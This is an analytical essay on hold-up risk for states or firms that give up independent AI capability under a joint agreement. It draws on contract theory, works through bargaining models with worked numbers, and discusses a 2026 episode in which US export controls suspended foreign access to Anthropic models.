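# Hold-up risk for parties who give up independent AI capability under a joint agreement

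## What hold-up is and why pooling AI capability invites it

In the economics of contracts, hold-up occurs when one party to an agreement has committed itself so far that it would lose a great deal by leaving, and a partner uses this dependence to demand better terms than the two had agreed. Economists worked out the idea for firms and their suppliers, but it also applies to artificial intelligence. Some agreements between states or companies would have a party give up its independent ability to build advanced AI by disbanding its programme, stopping development, or handing its computing hardware to a shared project. Its partners can then reopen the terms because it no longer has its own capability to fall back on.

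### The power plant and the coal mine

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two sign a long-term contract on quantity, quality and price. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can specify in advance which ones will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to produce, and because the contract never defined purity, the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The plant can ask to renegotiate, but it will probably have to pay a lot, because it was built beside this mine and hauling coal from another may be very expensive.

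This is an incomplete contract, meaning one that does not settle what happens in every situation that may arise. Whoever holds the residual control rights over an asset decides everything about it that the contract leaves open. Hart traces the mine's hold-up power to these rights, because the mine's owner chooses what kind of coal to dig. The plant has made a relationship-specific investment, meaning money, work or a sacrifice that is worth much less outside the relationship that called for it. It also has a poor outside option, which is what it could get by leaving the agreement and acting alone or with others.

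The most a partner can try to take is the quasi-rent, the part of an investment's value that the investor would lose if the relationship ended. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, work through a case with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher and rents it out at $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000. If nobody else at the site wants the press, losing the publisher costs the owner $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day, and the publisher can try to push the rent down by nearly that much. Now suppose a second publisher would pay $3,500 for the press where it stands. The first publisher can then take at most $2,000, the difference between the two rents. (Klein and colleagues keep the word quasi-rent for the $3,000 and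 call the $2,000 its appropriable part.)

The owner also bears $4,000 a day in capital costs, so the original rent only just covered his total costs. At $3,500 he loses $2,000 a day, but he accepts the demand because he would lose even more by removing the press.

Hold-up can arise even in a market that starts out competitive. Oliver Williamson called the change that follows commitment the "fundamental transformation". In UBS's profile *Oliver Williamson*, Hart explains it with the same coal mine. Any number of power companies could settle beside the mine, so the market is competitive until one of them builds, but after that the mine and that plant have only each other to deal with. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009) describes how bidding among many becomes an exchange among few. It adds that some of the dependence appears only while the parties carry out the contract, for instance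 as people learn skills that are useful mainly to the partner. A party considering an AI agreement therefore probably has more bargaining power before it commits than at any time afterwards, and it may not be able to tell at signing how dependent it will become.

### Where the loss arises

Economists agree on how hold-up arises but disagree about how it does harm. In one line of theory, developed by Williamson and by Klein and colleagues, the harm comes after the parties have committed. Williamson grants that most people keep their promises most of the time. Trouble starts when something unforeseen raises the stakes and the parties, who now depend on each other, put their effort into manoeuvring instead of adapting. For example, the publisher might say that his newspaper is doing badly and he can't keep paying the old rent. The press owner can hurt the publisher just as easily by alleging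 breakdowns and high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove. Klein and colleagues point out that this can happen even under an enforceable contract. The owner's threat to withdraw the press is credible, although illegal, because the newspaper would suffer at once and a court would take time to act.

The other line of work comes from Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. Their formal models assume that both sides can later see what the contract left out and have the money to pay, so bargaining always reaches the jointly best outcome. The plant gets its low-ash coal and only the price is at issue. The loss comes from investments that the parties decide not to make beforehand. A plant that foresees the mine's demand may locate halfway between several mines and accept higher transport costs for as long as it runs. Moore explains in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE,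 1986* that if the two sides will split the gains evenly, each keeps only fifty cents of every dollar it adds to the joint surplus, which weakens its incentive to invest. The investor also has a reason to spend on its own fallback, since a better fallback improves its bargaining position.

Hart notes an important exception. If the contract can specify the investment, the mine can pay the plant in advance for locating next door, to compensate it for the later hold-up. This doesn't work for the parts of the investment that no contract can specify, such as whether the plant installs a boiler that burns this particular coal efficiently. By analogy, partners could pay a party up front for closing a data centre, because they can check that it has done so, but they would find it much harder to pay for its best researchers' wholehearted effort on a shared project.

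The two lines differ partly in emphasis. Klein and colleagues also expect less specific investment, as well as standby facilities and larger inventories that would otherwise not be worth their cost. The founders of the second line have moved towards the first. Hart calls it a significant limitation that his model can't explain inefficient bargaining (except where a party is short of money), and Moore thinks losses after commitment matter even more than losses before it. The difference is still useful for judging an AI agreement, because the two accounts predict different symptoms. Williamson's predicts disputes, delays and reinterpreted clauses, whereas on Hart's an agreement may run without a quarrel because the parties were too wary to commit anything they would miss.

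### Three ways of giving up AI capability

The joint project is the shared AI programme that the agreement sets up. The host is the party with physical control of most of the project's assets, meaning that it possesses them and can switch them off or shut others out, whatever the contract says. The joining party gives up independent capability to take part. The most important assets are compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

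The joining party is in roughly the power plant's position, but worse off, because it gives up capability it could have used outside the agreement, while the plant only built something of little use elsewhere. Moore's version of the model assumes that an investment never reduces what the investor could get outside the relationship, but giving up AI capability does reduce it. Under an even split, the joining party would keep half of what its sacrifice adds to the joint gains, but its weaker bargaining position would also lose it half of what the sacrifice takes from its fallback. It should therefore be more reluctant to commit than the investor in the textbook case, unless its partners compensate it for the sacrifice in advance.

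How a party becomes exposed depends on what it gives up. A party that disarms lets its researchers go, deletes its model weights, and sells or scraps its hardware. To reverse this, it must hire people who have since taken other jobs, perhaps at the joint project, and then train new models from scratch.

A party that stops development can keep its staff, chips and existing models, but it falls behind if its partners continue. Rebuild time is how long a party would need to restore the capability it gave up, relative to a frontier that keeps moving. If the joint project advances, rebuild time can grow with each month the party complies. A halt that binds everyone equally, and that everyone observes, creates much less exposure to hold-up.

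When a joining party hands over its compute, the chips keep working in the host's building, so the transfer weakens the joining party's fallback and strengthens the host's. The joining party can get its hardware back only with the host's cooperation, and it would be seeking that cooperation after the two had fallen out.

The host can also depend on the joining party. If it relies on that party's engineers or on further deliveries of its chips, the joining party can make demands too, much as the publisher and the press owner could each hurt the other. The joining party's risk depends on the balance between the two sides' dependence. It can reduce that risk by staying within reach of more than one partner, as Hart's plant does, or by keeping staff, chips, models or know-how with which it could start again (retained capacity). Both options have drawbacks, and retained capacity may conflict with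 the agreement if its purpose is to reduce the number of parties able to build dangerous systems.

### Why the agreement will have gaps

Suppose an agreement promises the joining party access to the joint project's most capable model. Some years later, the host offers a slow service, a version without the tools that make the model useful, or access only after its own agencies have had the model for six months. Each of these arguably satisfies the wording, much as high-ash coal can satisfy the wording of a coal contract. The drafters could have added clauses on speed, tools and delay, but only for the kinds of AI system they could foresee.

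Williamson holds that all complex contracts are incomplete because people have limited foresight. He argues that the gaps get worse as the parties must adjust more features together, as more disturbances affect those features, and as the contract runs longer. An agreement meant to govern AI development for a decade or more has all three problems. He adds that most gaps are harmless, but that they become serious when the parties' dependence on each other makes the stakes high. Giving up independent AI capability creates this kind of dependence.

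Hart recounts a theoretical objection to taking incompleteness for granted. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that rational parties could write a game into the contract that makes up for what they cannot describe in advance. In the coal example, the mine's manager announces her costs and the plant may challenge the figure. If it does, she pays a large fine to a third party, and a test offer at a price between her figure and the plant's then reveals whether she lied. The plant collects the fine if she lied and pays one itself if she did not. Knowing this, she tells the truth. The reasoning is sound under its assumptions, but Hart knows of no contract that uses such a device, and he concludes that real parties are not fully rational. Moore admits that economists still have no watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete.

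The case for expecting gaps in an AI agreement therefore rests more on how people write contracts in practice than on proof that they couldn't write better ones. That seems enough for practical purposes. A device of this kind would also need someone able to collect a heavy fine from a government, or an equally dependable substitute.

### Hold-up is different from cheating

A party can hold up another without breaking any rule, whereas cheating means secretly breaking one, for example by training a prohibited model in a hidden data centre. Williamson (2005), in *The Economics of Governance*, describes hold-up as a defection from the spirit of cooperation to the letter of the contract. Hart uses the example of private prisons. Governments write elaborate contracts that cover food, hygiene, health care and much else but leave the quality of the guards largely open, so the contractor can save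 money by hiring unqualified ones.

The distinction matters because protections against cheating do little against hold-up. Inspectors can look for hidden violations such as undeclared chips, but a host that demands more in exchange for access has to do so openly, since the demand works only if the other side hears it. Thorough inspection might even make a joining party more vulnerable to hold-up, because a host that has confirmed every detail of the party's disarmament knows how little that party has to fall back on.

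Hold-up and breach sometimes overlap. The press owner who invents a breakdown is lying, and one who pulls out the press is openly in breach. A host could likewise cite maintenance or a security incident as grounds for suspending a partner's access, and the partner might never learn whether the reason was genuine. In all these cases, the leverage exists because the other party would lose too much by leaving.

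### What changes between states

Two firms in a dispute can go to court, but they seldom do. Williamson cites legal research which found that parties resolve most disputes by avoidance and self-help. He quotes a 32-year coal supply contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company that requires both sides to act in good faith to correct any "inequitable condition" that harms one of them, and to go to arbitration if they cannot agree within sixty days. Even so, Williamson observes in his 2009 lecture that the possibility of a final appeal to the courts limits what each side can threaten.

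Between states that limit is weak or absent. Grossman and Hart equate power with the ownership of assets, and Moore remarks that the society in their model is "legally structured", meaning that whoever owns an asset controls it. Across a border, a party can own an asset without controlling it. The joining party may hold undisputed title to a tenth of the chips in a data centre, but the host's government can still cut the power, refuse entry to foreign staff or seize the building. Physical control then often decides the outcome. Companies that share a legal system are better protected, although they lose much of that protection if the partner's assets lie abroad or the host's government takes over the project.

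A host could also ask a joining party for something unrelated to AI, such as a trade concession, a military base or support in a diplomatic dispute. The quasi-rent would limit how much the host could get, whatever it asked for. *States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) describes political hold-up, in which a state forgoes an otherwise productive investment because it would give another state more power to extract political concessions.

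Carnegie's results are moderately encouraging about whether institutions can reduce hold-up. She finds that the World Trade Organization increases trade most between politically dissimilar states, which have the most reason to fear each other's leverage. Membership also increases fixed capital investment and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts. She attributes these effects to the organisation's help in enforcing agreements. The finding may apply less well to AI. Because trade is ongoing, a wronged state can usually retaliate with tariffs, but a party that has handed over its chips and disbanded its laboratories has much less left to withhold.

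## List what would be given up and how long it would take to rebuild

A party considering joining should first list what it has today and would no longer have three years into the agreement. Williamson's classification of specific investments helps, mainly because it covers more than machines. An asset can depend on a partner because of its location (site specificity), its design (physical), what people have learned by working with it (human), or the single customer its capacity was built to serve (dedicated). Later writers added timing, since some assets are worth much less if they arrive late.

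The firmest figures on rebuilding AI capability are for data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites two from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The fastest frontier data centre to date took about 4 months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale should take 12 months. An ordinary government project would probably take longer. Finke's scenario also involves a state that already has its chips, while a party that had handed its chips to the host would first have to get them back or buy new ones.

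Apart from the construction times, the speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Item and kind of specificity | Lost on joining | Recoverable on leaving | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres (site) | Physical control, which passes to the host | The chips, if the host releases them; otherwise new ones | Finke's 4 to 12 months for the building, plus any wait for chips |
| Model weights (physical) | Little if the party keeps a copy, everything if it deletes them | The old model, by now out of date | Days from a copy; months if the party must train again |
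| Research staff and unwritten know-how (human) | The team, and its experience of working together | Those who are willing to come back | Probably a year or more |
| Data (physical) | Exclusive use, and the flow of new data from the party's own users | Stored datasets | At once for old data; new data only after users return |
| Places in the chip supply chain (dedicated) | Orders with chip makers, or customers other than the joint project | A new place in the queue, or new customers | Depends on other firms' commitments |
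| Software built around the joint model (physical and human) | Easy switching to other models | Most of the code, after rework | Weeks to months if a comparable model is available |
| Position relative to the frontier (temporal) | Some ground in every month that others advance | The old position, but only by moving faster than the leaders | Years, possibly never |

Weights and data differ from everything else in the table because copying them costs almost nothing. A party can give the joint project its best model and keep a copy, so the main risk is a clause that requires it to delete that copy.

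Know-how is harder to judge. Much of a laboratory's knowledge about training large models, such as which early signs mean that an expensive run is going wrong, exists only in its employees' heads. If those employees move to the joint project, they will learn more than they would have at home, so the party's potential capability may grow. But the party can use that capability only if they would return after a quarrel, which is less likely once they have settled in the host's country and work with tools that exist only there.

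The supply-chain row covers both buyers and suppliers, who need different advice. A buyer of chips loses its place in the queue. A supplier that expands a factory for the joint project may be left with capacity that nobody else wants, but if nobody else can make its product, the host depends on it too. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) argues that leverage at such chokepoints is valuable in almost every technological future. A party with this leverage should be more reluctant to give it up than to give up a mediocre model.

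### Money spent and capability allowed to lapse

The items in the table lock a party in either because it spends money on relationship-specific investments, such as a factory extension or software written for the joint model, or because it stops doing something and gradually loses the ability to do it.

Money spent is the easier of the two to assess. It appears in the accounts, and the loss is at most roughly the cost of buying the same thing elsewhere, plus the cost of the delay. The amount already paid doesn't measure the partners' leverage, though, because they can only try to capture the quasi-rent, as in the printing press example.

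When a party lets its independent AI capability lapse, the loss keeps growing as the frontier advances, even if nobody makes another decision. This loss doesn't appear on any invoice, and the lapse may look like a saving because the party no longer pays for researchers or electricity. Spending more later may not rebuild the capability quickly, since few people have the right experience and they have other jobs. Microsoft had to consider this while it relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. Compensation is also harder to calculate at signing, because the eventual loss depends on how far the frontier moves, and neither side knows that.

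A government can let a capability lapse and make a specific investment in the same decision, for example by closing its laboratory and spending the savings on adapting its ministries' software to the joint model. An inventory that lists only the spending would miss the lost capability, which is the more serious of the two.

### Catching up with a moving frontier

Restoring the old capability is the smaller part of the job. A party can do some of the work in parallel, such as hiring while it builds, so the slowest task determines when training can begin. If construction takes 12 months and training a model takes another 6 (the second figure is an assumption), the party regains its old capability 18 months after it leaves. This might get easier with time, because better methods make it cheaper to reproduce an old model.

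Meanwhile the leaders have moved on. Say the party complied for T months before leaving and needs R months to restore what it had. If the frontier moved steadily throughout, the party has fallen T + R months further behind than it was at signing. If it then advances s times as fast as the leaders, it closes s − 1 months of the gap each month, so the time from leaving to regaining its old relative position is

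R + (T + R) / (s − 1).

After two years of compliance and 18 months of restoration, a party is 42 months behind the leaders. If it can then move twice as fast as they do, it needs another 42 months to catch up, or five years in total including the restoration. At one and a half times their speed the total is eight and a half years, and at equal speed it never catches up. A follower can be faster than a leader because it knows what has worked and can copy some of it, but nobody can be sure how much faster.

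Open models, which anyone can download and run, could greatly shorten the rebuild. Finke assumes that US models are about 7 months ahead of China's, and since Chinese developers release many of their strong models openly, 7 months is a rough estimate of how far the best open models trail the leaders. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reported during the events of June 2026, described below, that open Chinese systems matched the top American ones, but a newspaper's summary is weaker evidence than a measured lag. A party that leaves, spends 12 months building a data centre and then starts from an open model would be 7 months behind instead of 42. If it then progressed at twice the leaders' speed, it would catch up 19 months after leaving instead of five years, provided it still had people who could develop the model further.

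A joining party's exposure may depend more on the availability of open models, which it doesn't control, than on anything in its own inventory. An agreement meant to limit dangerous AI would probably restrict open releases, and it would bind Chinese developers too if China signed. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe a future in which laboratories learn to block distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs) and keep their methods secret. Followers would then lose the good starting point and much of their extra speed.

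Finke points out that AI can still advance under a cap on training compute, through better data and algorithms. A party that also disbanded its research team would fall behind its partners under such a cap, even if everyone obeyed the rules. This is one reason to consider keeping a reserve of researchers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government export control directive covering two models: Mythos 5, the company's most capable, and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models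 off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

Foreign customers had little reason to expect this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commerce Department required a licence for every foreign person worldwide and treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had said in three earlier advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and the industry relied on those opinions. A lawyer advising a customer in May would probably have said that US export law didn't apply to its subscription.

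On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, and a set of US organisations that run critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026, for CNN) reported that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Users abroad could return to Fable 5 the next day. For Mythos 5, IBTimes UK reported only that Anthropic planned to work with US officials to give more partners access, both in the US and overseas.

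Users abroad who lost access ranged from ordinary subscribers to governments. According to Winter-Levy and colleagues, Anthropic had announced less than two weeks before the order that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The European Commission had also recently gained access to the company's latest models. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported, citing US officials and company executives, that the Pentagon and other US agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models during the suspension.

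This episode shows dependence but not renegotiation, since there is no sign that Washington asked the European Commission or any other foreign user for something in return for restoring access. The reported trigger was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government bargained with Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company agreed to detect and address security risks. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes the allies as collateral damage of a domestic decision. The allies also had not closed their own laboratories in exchange for Fable 5.

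The episode still shows how much faster access can be lost than replaced. The host's government ended access in an evening, while a replacement data centre takes months at best. A government that did want concessions could use the same power, and the other side would have to decide whether to concede long before it could rebuild anything.

*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, claims that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. This is closer to hold-up, but even here Britain had not shut down a frontier programme to win the relationship.

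### Parties with no frontier capability to lose

Most middle powers (significant states other than the United States and China) have no frontier AI programme. One could object that hold-up is the wrong thing for them to worry about, because a country that could never have trained a frontier model loses very little by promising not to. The figures lend this some support. According to ECFR, the United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, against 13 from all other countries combined. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise holds that no middle power can individually match either country.

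The objection seems right about frontier models, but a middle power can lose other things by joining. Some have substantial compute, though it falls short of the frontier. For example, the EU's AI Gigafactories initiative is to invest €20 billion in supercomputer facilities, which ECFR considers necessary for training sovereign AI models. A member that folded such capacity into a foreign project would miss it later. A country can also become dependent after it joins, as its ministries and firms build on the joint model and drop other suppliers. And a promise not to develop frontier AI rules out developing it jointly with others, which is the only way most of these countries could do it.

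The value of that last option is disputed. Leicht sets out the case for using it. If the best systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States is too volatile to rely on, then a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those who have one. He proposes a coalition that starts with the EU, Canada and Australia and is open to Britain, Japan and South Korea. But he is himself a sceptic, and says some readers will take the plan as proof that the idea could never work. He also expects Washington to try to buy off individual members.

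Winter-Levy and colleagues are less willing to plan around one future, and they advise governments to preserve their options and gather information when the right choice isn't clear. They think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the frontier premium, their term for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The premium also largely determines what a partner can extract. When it is small, a country that loses access can switch to something nearly as good, so a threat to cut it off has little force. Brookings argues that middle powers can collectively preserve meaningful technological agency. That goal is much less ambitious than Leicht's moonshot, but it still requires them to keep some capability to pool.

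On present evidence, the hedging strategy looks better for most of them, since a lag of about 7 months leaves a usable fallback for many purposes. The fallback is less useful for cyber defence, where a few months can matter a lot. Leicht's argument would be much stronger if the premium grew, but his remedy also creates a hold-up problem. He suggests that members commit most of their funding, talent and infrastructure in advance to stop them from defecting. The harder it is to withdraw those contributions, the more a member that hosts the data centres could later demand from the rest.

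Hold-up is the right worry for a party that would be much worse off if the agreement collapsed after a few years than if it had never signed. The United States, China or a leading AI company would clearly be in that position if it disbanded its programme. A country would probably be in it too if it dedicated a scarce part of the chip supply chain to the joint project, or put most of its AI budget into a coalition's data centres abroad. A country that only buys access, and keeps its software portable, would end up roughly where it started. Its problem, like that of Fable 5's foreign users, is that someone else can switch the model off. It should seek second suppliers and guarantees of supply before it seeks elaborate protection against renegotiation.

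## Calculate what the other side could extract

A party's exposure depends on what it would lose, how long it would take to rebuild, and what its partners would have without it. A simple bargaining model combines these factors.

### The running example

Party A hosts the joint project, and party B is considering whether to join. The project would be worth V = 100 over its life, in some unit they can divide, such as money or access to computing. If B never joins, A can get a = 40 on its own and B can get b = 20. Working together therefore creates a gain of 100 − 40 − 20 = 40.

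Suppose each side gets what it could have had alone plus half the gain. B's share is then

b + (V − a − b)/2 = (V + b − a)/2,

and A's is (V + a − b)/2. At signing B gets (100 + 20 − 40)/2 = 40, and A gets 60. Economists call this split the Nash bargaining solution. Grossman, Hart and Moore use it in their theory, as de Meza and Lockwood (2003), in *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, explain. It applies to two parties. With three, almost anything can happen, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give an example in which any division at all is a possible outcome.

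B now hands over its compute and disbands its team, and b falls from 20 to 5 because B would have to rebuild. If the original 20 would have come in evenly over ten years, a five-year rebuild leaves 10, and the rebuilding itself might cost another 5. Meanwhile, a rises to 70 because A runs B's chips in its own building and no longer competes with B.

If A reopens the terms at this point, the project is still worth 100, but A could get 70 by leaving and B could get 5, so staying together adds only 100 − 70 − 5 = 25. If they split that equally, B gets 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 and A gets 70 + 12.5 = 82.5. B's quasi-rent is 35, which is the 40 it was promised minus the 5 it could get by leaving. A takes 22.5 of that by reducing B's share from 40 to 17.5. It can't get the rest because B can also refuse, which would leave A with 70 instead of 82.5.

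If B foresees this, it doesn't join, because it would have 20 by staying out, and the gain of 40 is lost. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) describes the same decision on a luxury yacht. The chef could spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to a rich customer. He doesn't, because he expects to keep only 80 after bargaining with the customer and the yacht's owner, who can exclude him from the galley.

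A could solve this by paying B in advance, as Hart's mine could pay the power plant. Slightly more than 2.5 would make B willing to join, and A could afford it because it expects 82.5 instead of 40. But B would then get barely more than 20, instead of the 40 it was due under the original terms. B would do much better if A could make a believable promise not to reopen those terms. A should want this too if B would otherwise stay out, because A gets 60 under the original terms and only 40 alone. In principle, A should be willing to spend up to 20 on making its promise believable.

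### The gap between the two fallbacks

B's share can also be written as (V − (a − b))/2, so for a given V it depends only on the gap between the two fallbacks, a − b. The handover widens that gap by 45, from 20 to 65, and B loses half of the increase, which is the 22.5 above.

Only 15 of that increase comes from B's own weakness. The other 30 comes from the host's greater strength, so an assessment that looked only at what B gave up would miss two thirds of its loss. A common rule of thumb has this flaw. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, notes that theoretical models often assume a partner can take half the value of the specific assets, and gives the example of the capacity Fisher Body built to make car bodies for General Motors. That rule would put B's exposure at 7.5, half of the 15 it lost and a third of its real exposure.

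Lowering the host's fallback by one point is therefore worth as much to B as raising B's own by one point. If B disarmed completely but a were held at 40, renegotiation would give B 32.5. If B instead kept its full fallback of 20 while a rose to 70, it would get 25. Limiting the host helps B more here only because a had further to move. What the host could do with the chips the day after a split deserves at least as much of B's advisers' time as protecting their own laboratory, though they will probably find it more natural to focus on the laboratory.

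### When hold-up is likely but not certain

The calculation so far assumes that A will certainly reopen the terms. A court, a treaty or concern for its reputation might stop it, so let p be the probability of hold-up. B then expects 40 − 22.5p from joining, and it joins if this is at least 20. B therefore stays out only if p is above 20/22.5, or about 0.89.

If a rises to 90 instead of 70, renegotiation leaves B with 7.5. It then expects 40 − 32.5p, and the limit falls to about 0.62. More generally, the highest acceptable p is

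the gain from cooperating ÷ the increase in the gap between the fallbacks,

which is 40/45 in the first case and 40/65 in the second. A stronger host also has more to win by reopening the terms (32.5 instead of 22.5), so p itself probably rises as the limit on p comes down.

The figure of 0.89 makes joining look safer than it is, for at least two reasons. One is that talks can fail. If half of all hold-up attempts break up the project, B gets 5 in those cases and 17.5 in the others, an average of 11.25. This lowers the limit on p to about 0.70.

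The other is that B may be in a hurry. Once its ministries run on the joint model, a suspension hurts it every day, while the host can wait. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) compares this to a strike, where the union's bargaining power grows with its strike fund and the firm's with its stock of finished goods. In the simplest model that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein set out, a party three times as impatient as its partner gets a quarter of the gain instead of half. For B this would mean 5 + 25/4 = 11.25, which again gives a limit of about 0.70. A government that dislikes risk would set its limit even lower.

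### A different bargaining rule

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, dispute the formula's assumption that a better fallback always brings a better deal. They argue that an outside option makes no difference unless the party would really take it, and their prediction did well against the conventional one in the laboratory. Muthoo illustrates the point with a house that the owner values at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000. If both are equally patient, they settle on £60,000. An offer of £59,000 from someone else doesn't help the owner, because the buyer knows she would rather have £60,000. An offer of £63,000 raises the price to £63,000, because the buyer only has to match it.

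Under this rule, the two parties split the whole 100 equally unless one of them could get more than 50 by leaving. At signing, neither can, so B gets 50. After the handover, A could get 70 by leaving, so A takes 70 and B gets 30.

| Fallbacks when the parties bargain | B's share if they split the gain | B's share if an outside option counts only above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At signing (a = 40, b = 20) | 40 | 50 |
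| After the handover (a = 70, b = 5) | 17.5 | 30 |
| After the handover, stronger host (a = 90, b = 5) | 7.5 | 10 |
| After the handover, host held at its old level (a = 40, b = 5) | 32.5 | 50 |
| After the handover, B keeps its old fallback (a = 70, b = 20) | 25 | 30 |

Hold-up does less harm under the second rule. B gets 30 even if hold-up is certain, which is more than the 20 it had alone, so it joins whatever p is. If *a* were 90, B would join only if 50 − 40p is at least 20, which means p is at most 0.75.

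Under this rule, keeping a small programme does not increase B's share of the deal, although it still helps B if the talks collapse. Raising b from 5 to 20 adds nothing to B's share. While a stays at 70, no increase in b can improve the deal, because once b passes 30 the two parties would do better apart. B does gain a full point for each point taken off a, until a is down to 50. Limiting the host therefore helps B under both rules, while strengthening B a little helps under only one.

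B also gains more from working hard for the project under the second rule. If A can always get 70 elsewhere and takes exactly that, B keeps every point it adds to V, instead of half. De Meza and Lockwood show this effect and its limit by reworking the yacht example. A skipper can raise the value of a cruise from 80 to 100 by researching the route, which costs him 11. The chef owns the yacht and could earn 50 without him. If they split the gain, his share rises from 25 to 35, which is less than the research costs him, so he doesn't do it. If the chef takes just her 50, his share rises from 30 to 50, so he does the research.

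Now suppose the skipper also has the keel altered so that the yacht can enter more ports, which brings his cost to 16. The chef would keep the better keel if he left, so her fallback rises to 60. His share rises by only 10, from 30 to 40, which is less than his cost, so he does neither job. B's engineers would be in the skipper's position whenever their work stays in the host's data centre after they go home. Improvements to the training software, for example, would raise both V and a.

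### Which rule fits

The choice depends on whether a party can benefit from its alternative while bargaining continues. According to *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?* (de Meza and Lockwood, 1998), the standard results hold if it can, but the outcome may be very different if taking the alternative ends the bargaining. For the house owner, living in the house during negotiations is the first kind of alternative. Another buyer's offer is the second, because accepting it leaves her with nothing to sell.

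A host with physical control may well be in the first position, because it can restrict B's access and run the joint data centres for its own purposes while it negotiates for a year. Splitting the gain is then the better model. The second rule fits better if A can get its 70 only by ending the project for good, perhaps because another partner will replace B only after B has left.

Real disputes may mix the two. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* distinguishes three ways of failing to agree: the talks drag on, an outside event ends them, or one side walks out. When delay pushes the parties to settle, the fallbacks in the formula should be what each party gets during the deadlock. When the main danger is that an election or a security crisis ends the project, the fallbacks should be what each party would have after that event. What a party could get by walking out matters only if it is more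 than the formula already gives that party.

Suppose a long dispute would leave A with the equivalent of 50, because B's engineers would stop work, and B's fallback is 5 in every case. Splitting the gain from agreement equally gives A 72.5 and B 27.5. A would get only 70 by walking out, so threatening to leave changes nothing. If the dispute would leave A with only 30, the same split would give it 62.5. A's threat to leave would then be credible, so A would get 70 and B 30. With these fallbacks, B gets between 17.5 and 30, depending on how well A could withstand a dispute.

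The second rule also depends on when a party can leave. It assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve the terms. If a party can instead credibly threaten to leave unless its own demand is accepted, the theory no longer gives a single answer. A host that announces a public deadline might therefore get more than 70. For planning, B should probably use the split-the-gain figure of 17.5 and treat 30 as what it might get if the host really has to choose between staying and leaving.

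### Estimating V, a and b

A government can't value a frontier model precisely, but it can estimate these numbers by putting the outcomes on one scale. B's ministers could set the value of the whole joint project at 100 and ask what share of it they would accept in place of having only their own programme. Their answer is b before joining. To find b after the handover, they could ask the same question about starting again from nothing, taking into account the time and costs of rebuilding.

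To estimate what the host, A, would have if B left, B can start from what A would have achieved alone and add the part of each of B's contributions that would keep working for A. Chips in A's building would keep nearly all their value unless they depended on something only B could supply. From a team of engineers, A would keep the value of the finished code and of anyone who chose to stay. B should then add something for A no longer having B as a competitor, which can raise a even if no chips change hands. It would make sense to give this job to people with no part in negotiating the agreement, and to tell them to argue as the host's advisers would.

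V is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how far AI advances and whether the partners can work together. The people who know most about it are often promoting the project.

The effect of an error depends on which estimate is wrong. Here, each estimate in turn is off by 10% in the direction that makes joining less attractive, assuming the gain is split equally.

| What is 10% off | Loss from hold-up | Highest p at which B should join |
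|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5 | 0.89 |
| V is 90, not 100 | 22.5 | 0.67 |
| a after the handover is 77, not 70 | 26 | 0.77 |
| b before joining is 22, not 20 | 23.5 | 0.81 |
| a before joining is 44, not 40 | 20.5 | 0.88 |
| b after the handover is 4.5, not 5 | 22.75 | 0.88 |

When B is deciding whether to join, overestimating V is the most dangerous error, because it makes the risk look better rewarded than it is without changing what A can take. If V were below 75, it would be less than the two parties' combined fallbacks after the handover, and A would do better to leave with its 70 than to share anything. When B is deciding how much protection to demand, the host's fallback after the handover matters most. B's own fallback after the handover hardly matters in the table, but only because it is so small. An adviser who put it at 15, assuming the old team would come back, would be off by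 much more than 10%.

B also can't observe a directly, and the host has reasons to understate it before signing, so that B feels safe, and to overstate it in a dispute, so that B concedes. Sloof, an economist who has studied hold-up, points out that the parties normally have private information, which may change the outcome considerably. Muthoo adds that private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. For example, B might mistake a true statement about the host's alternatives for a bluff and refuse a demand it should accept.

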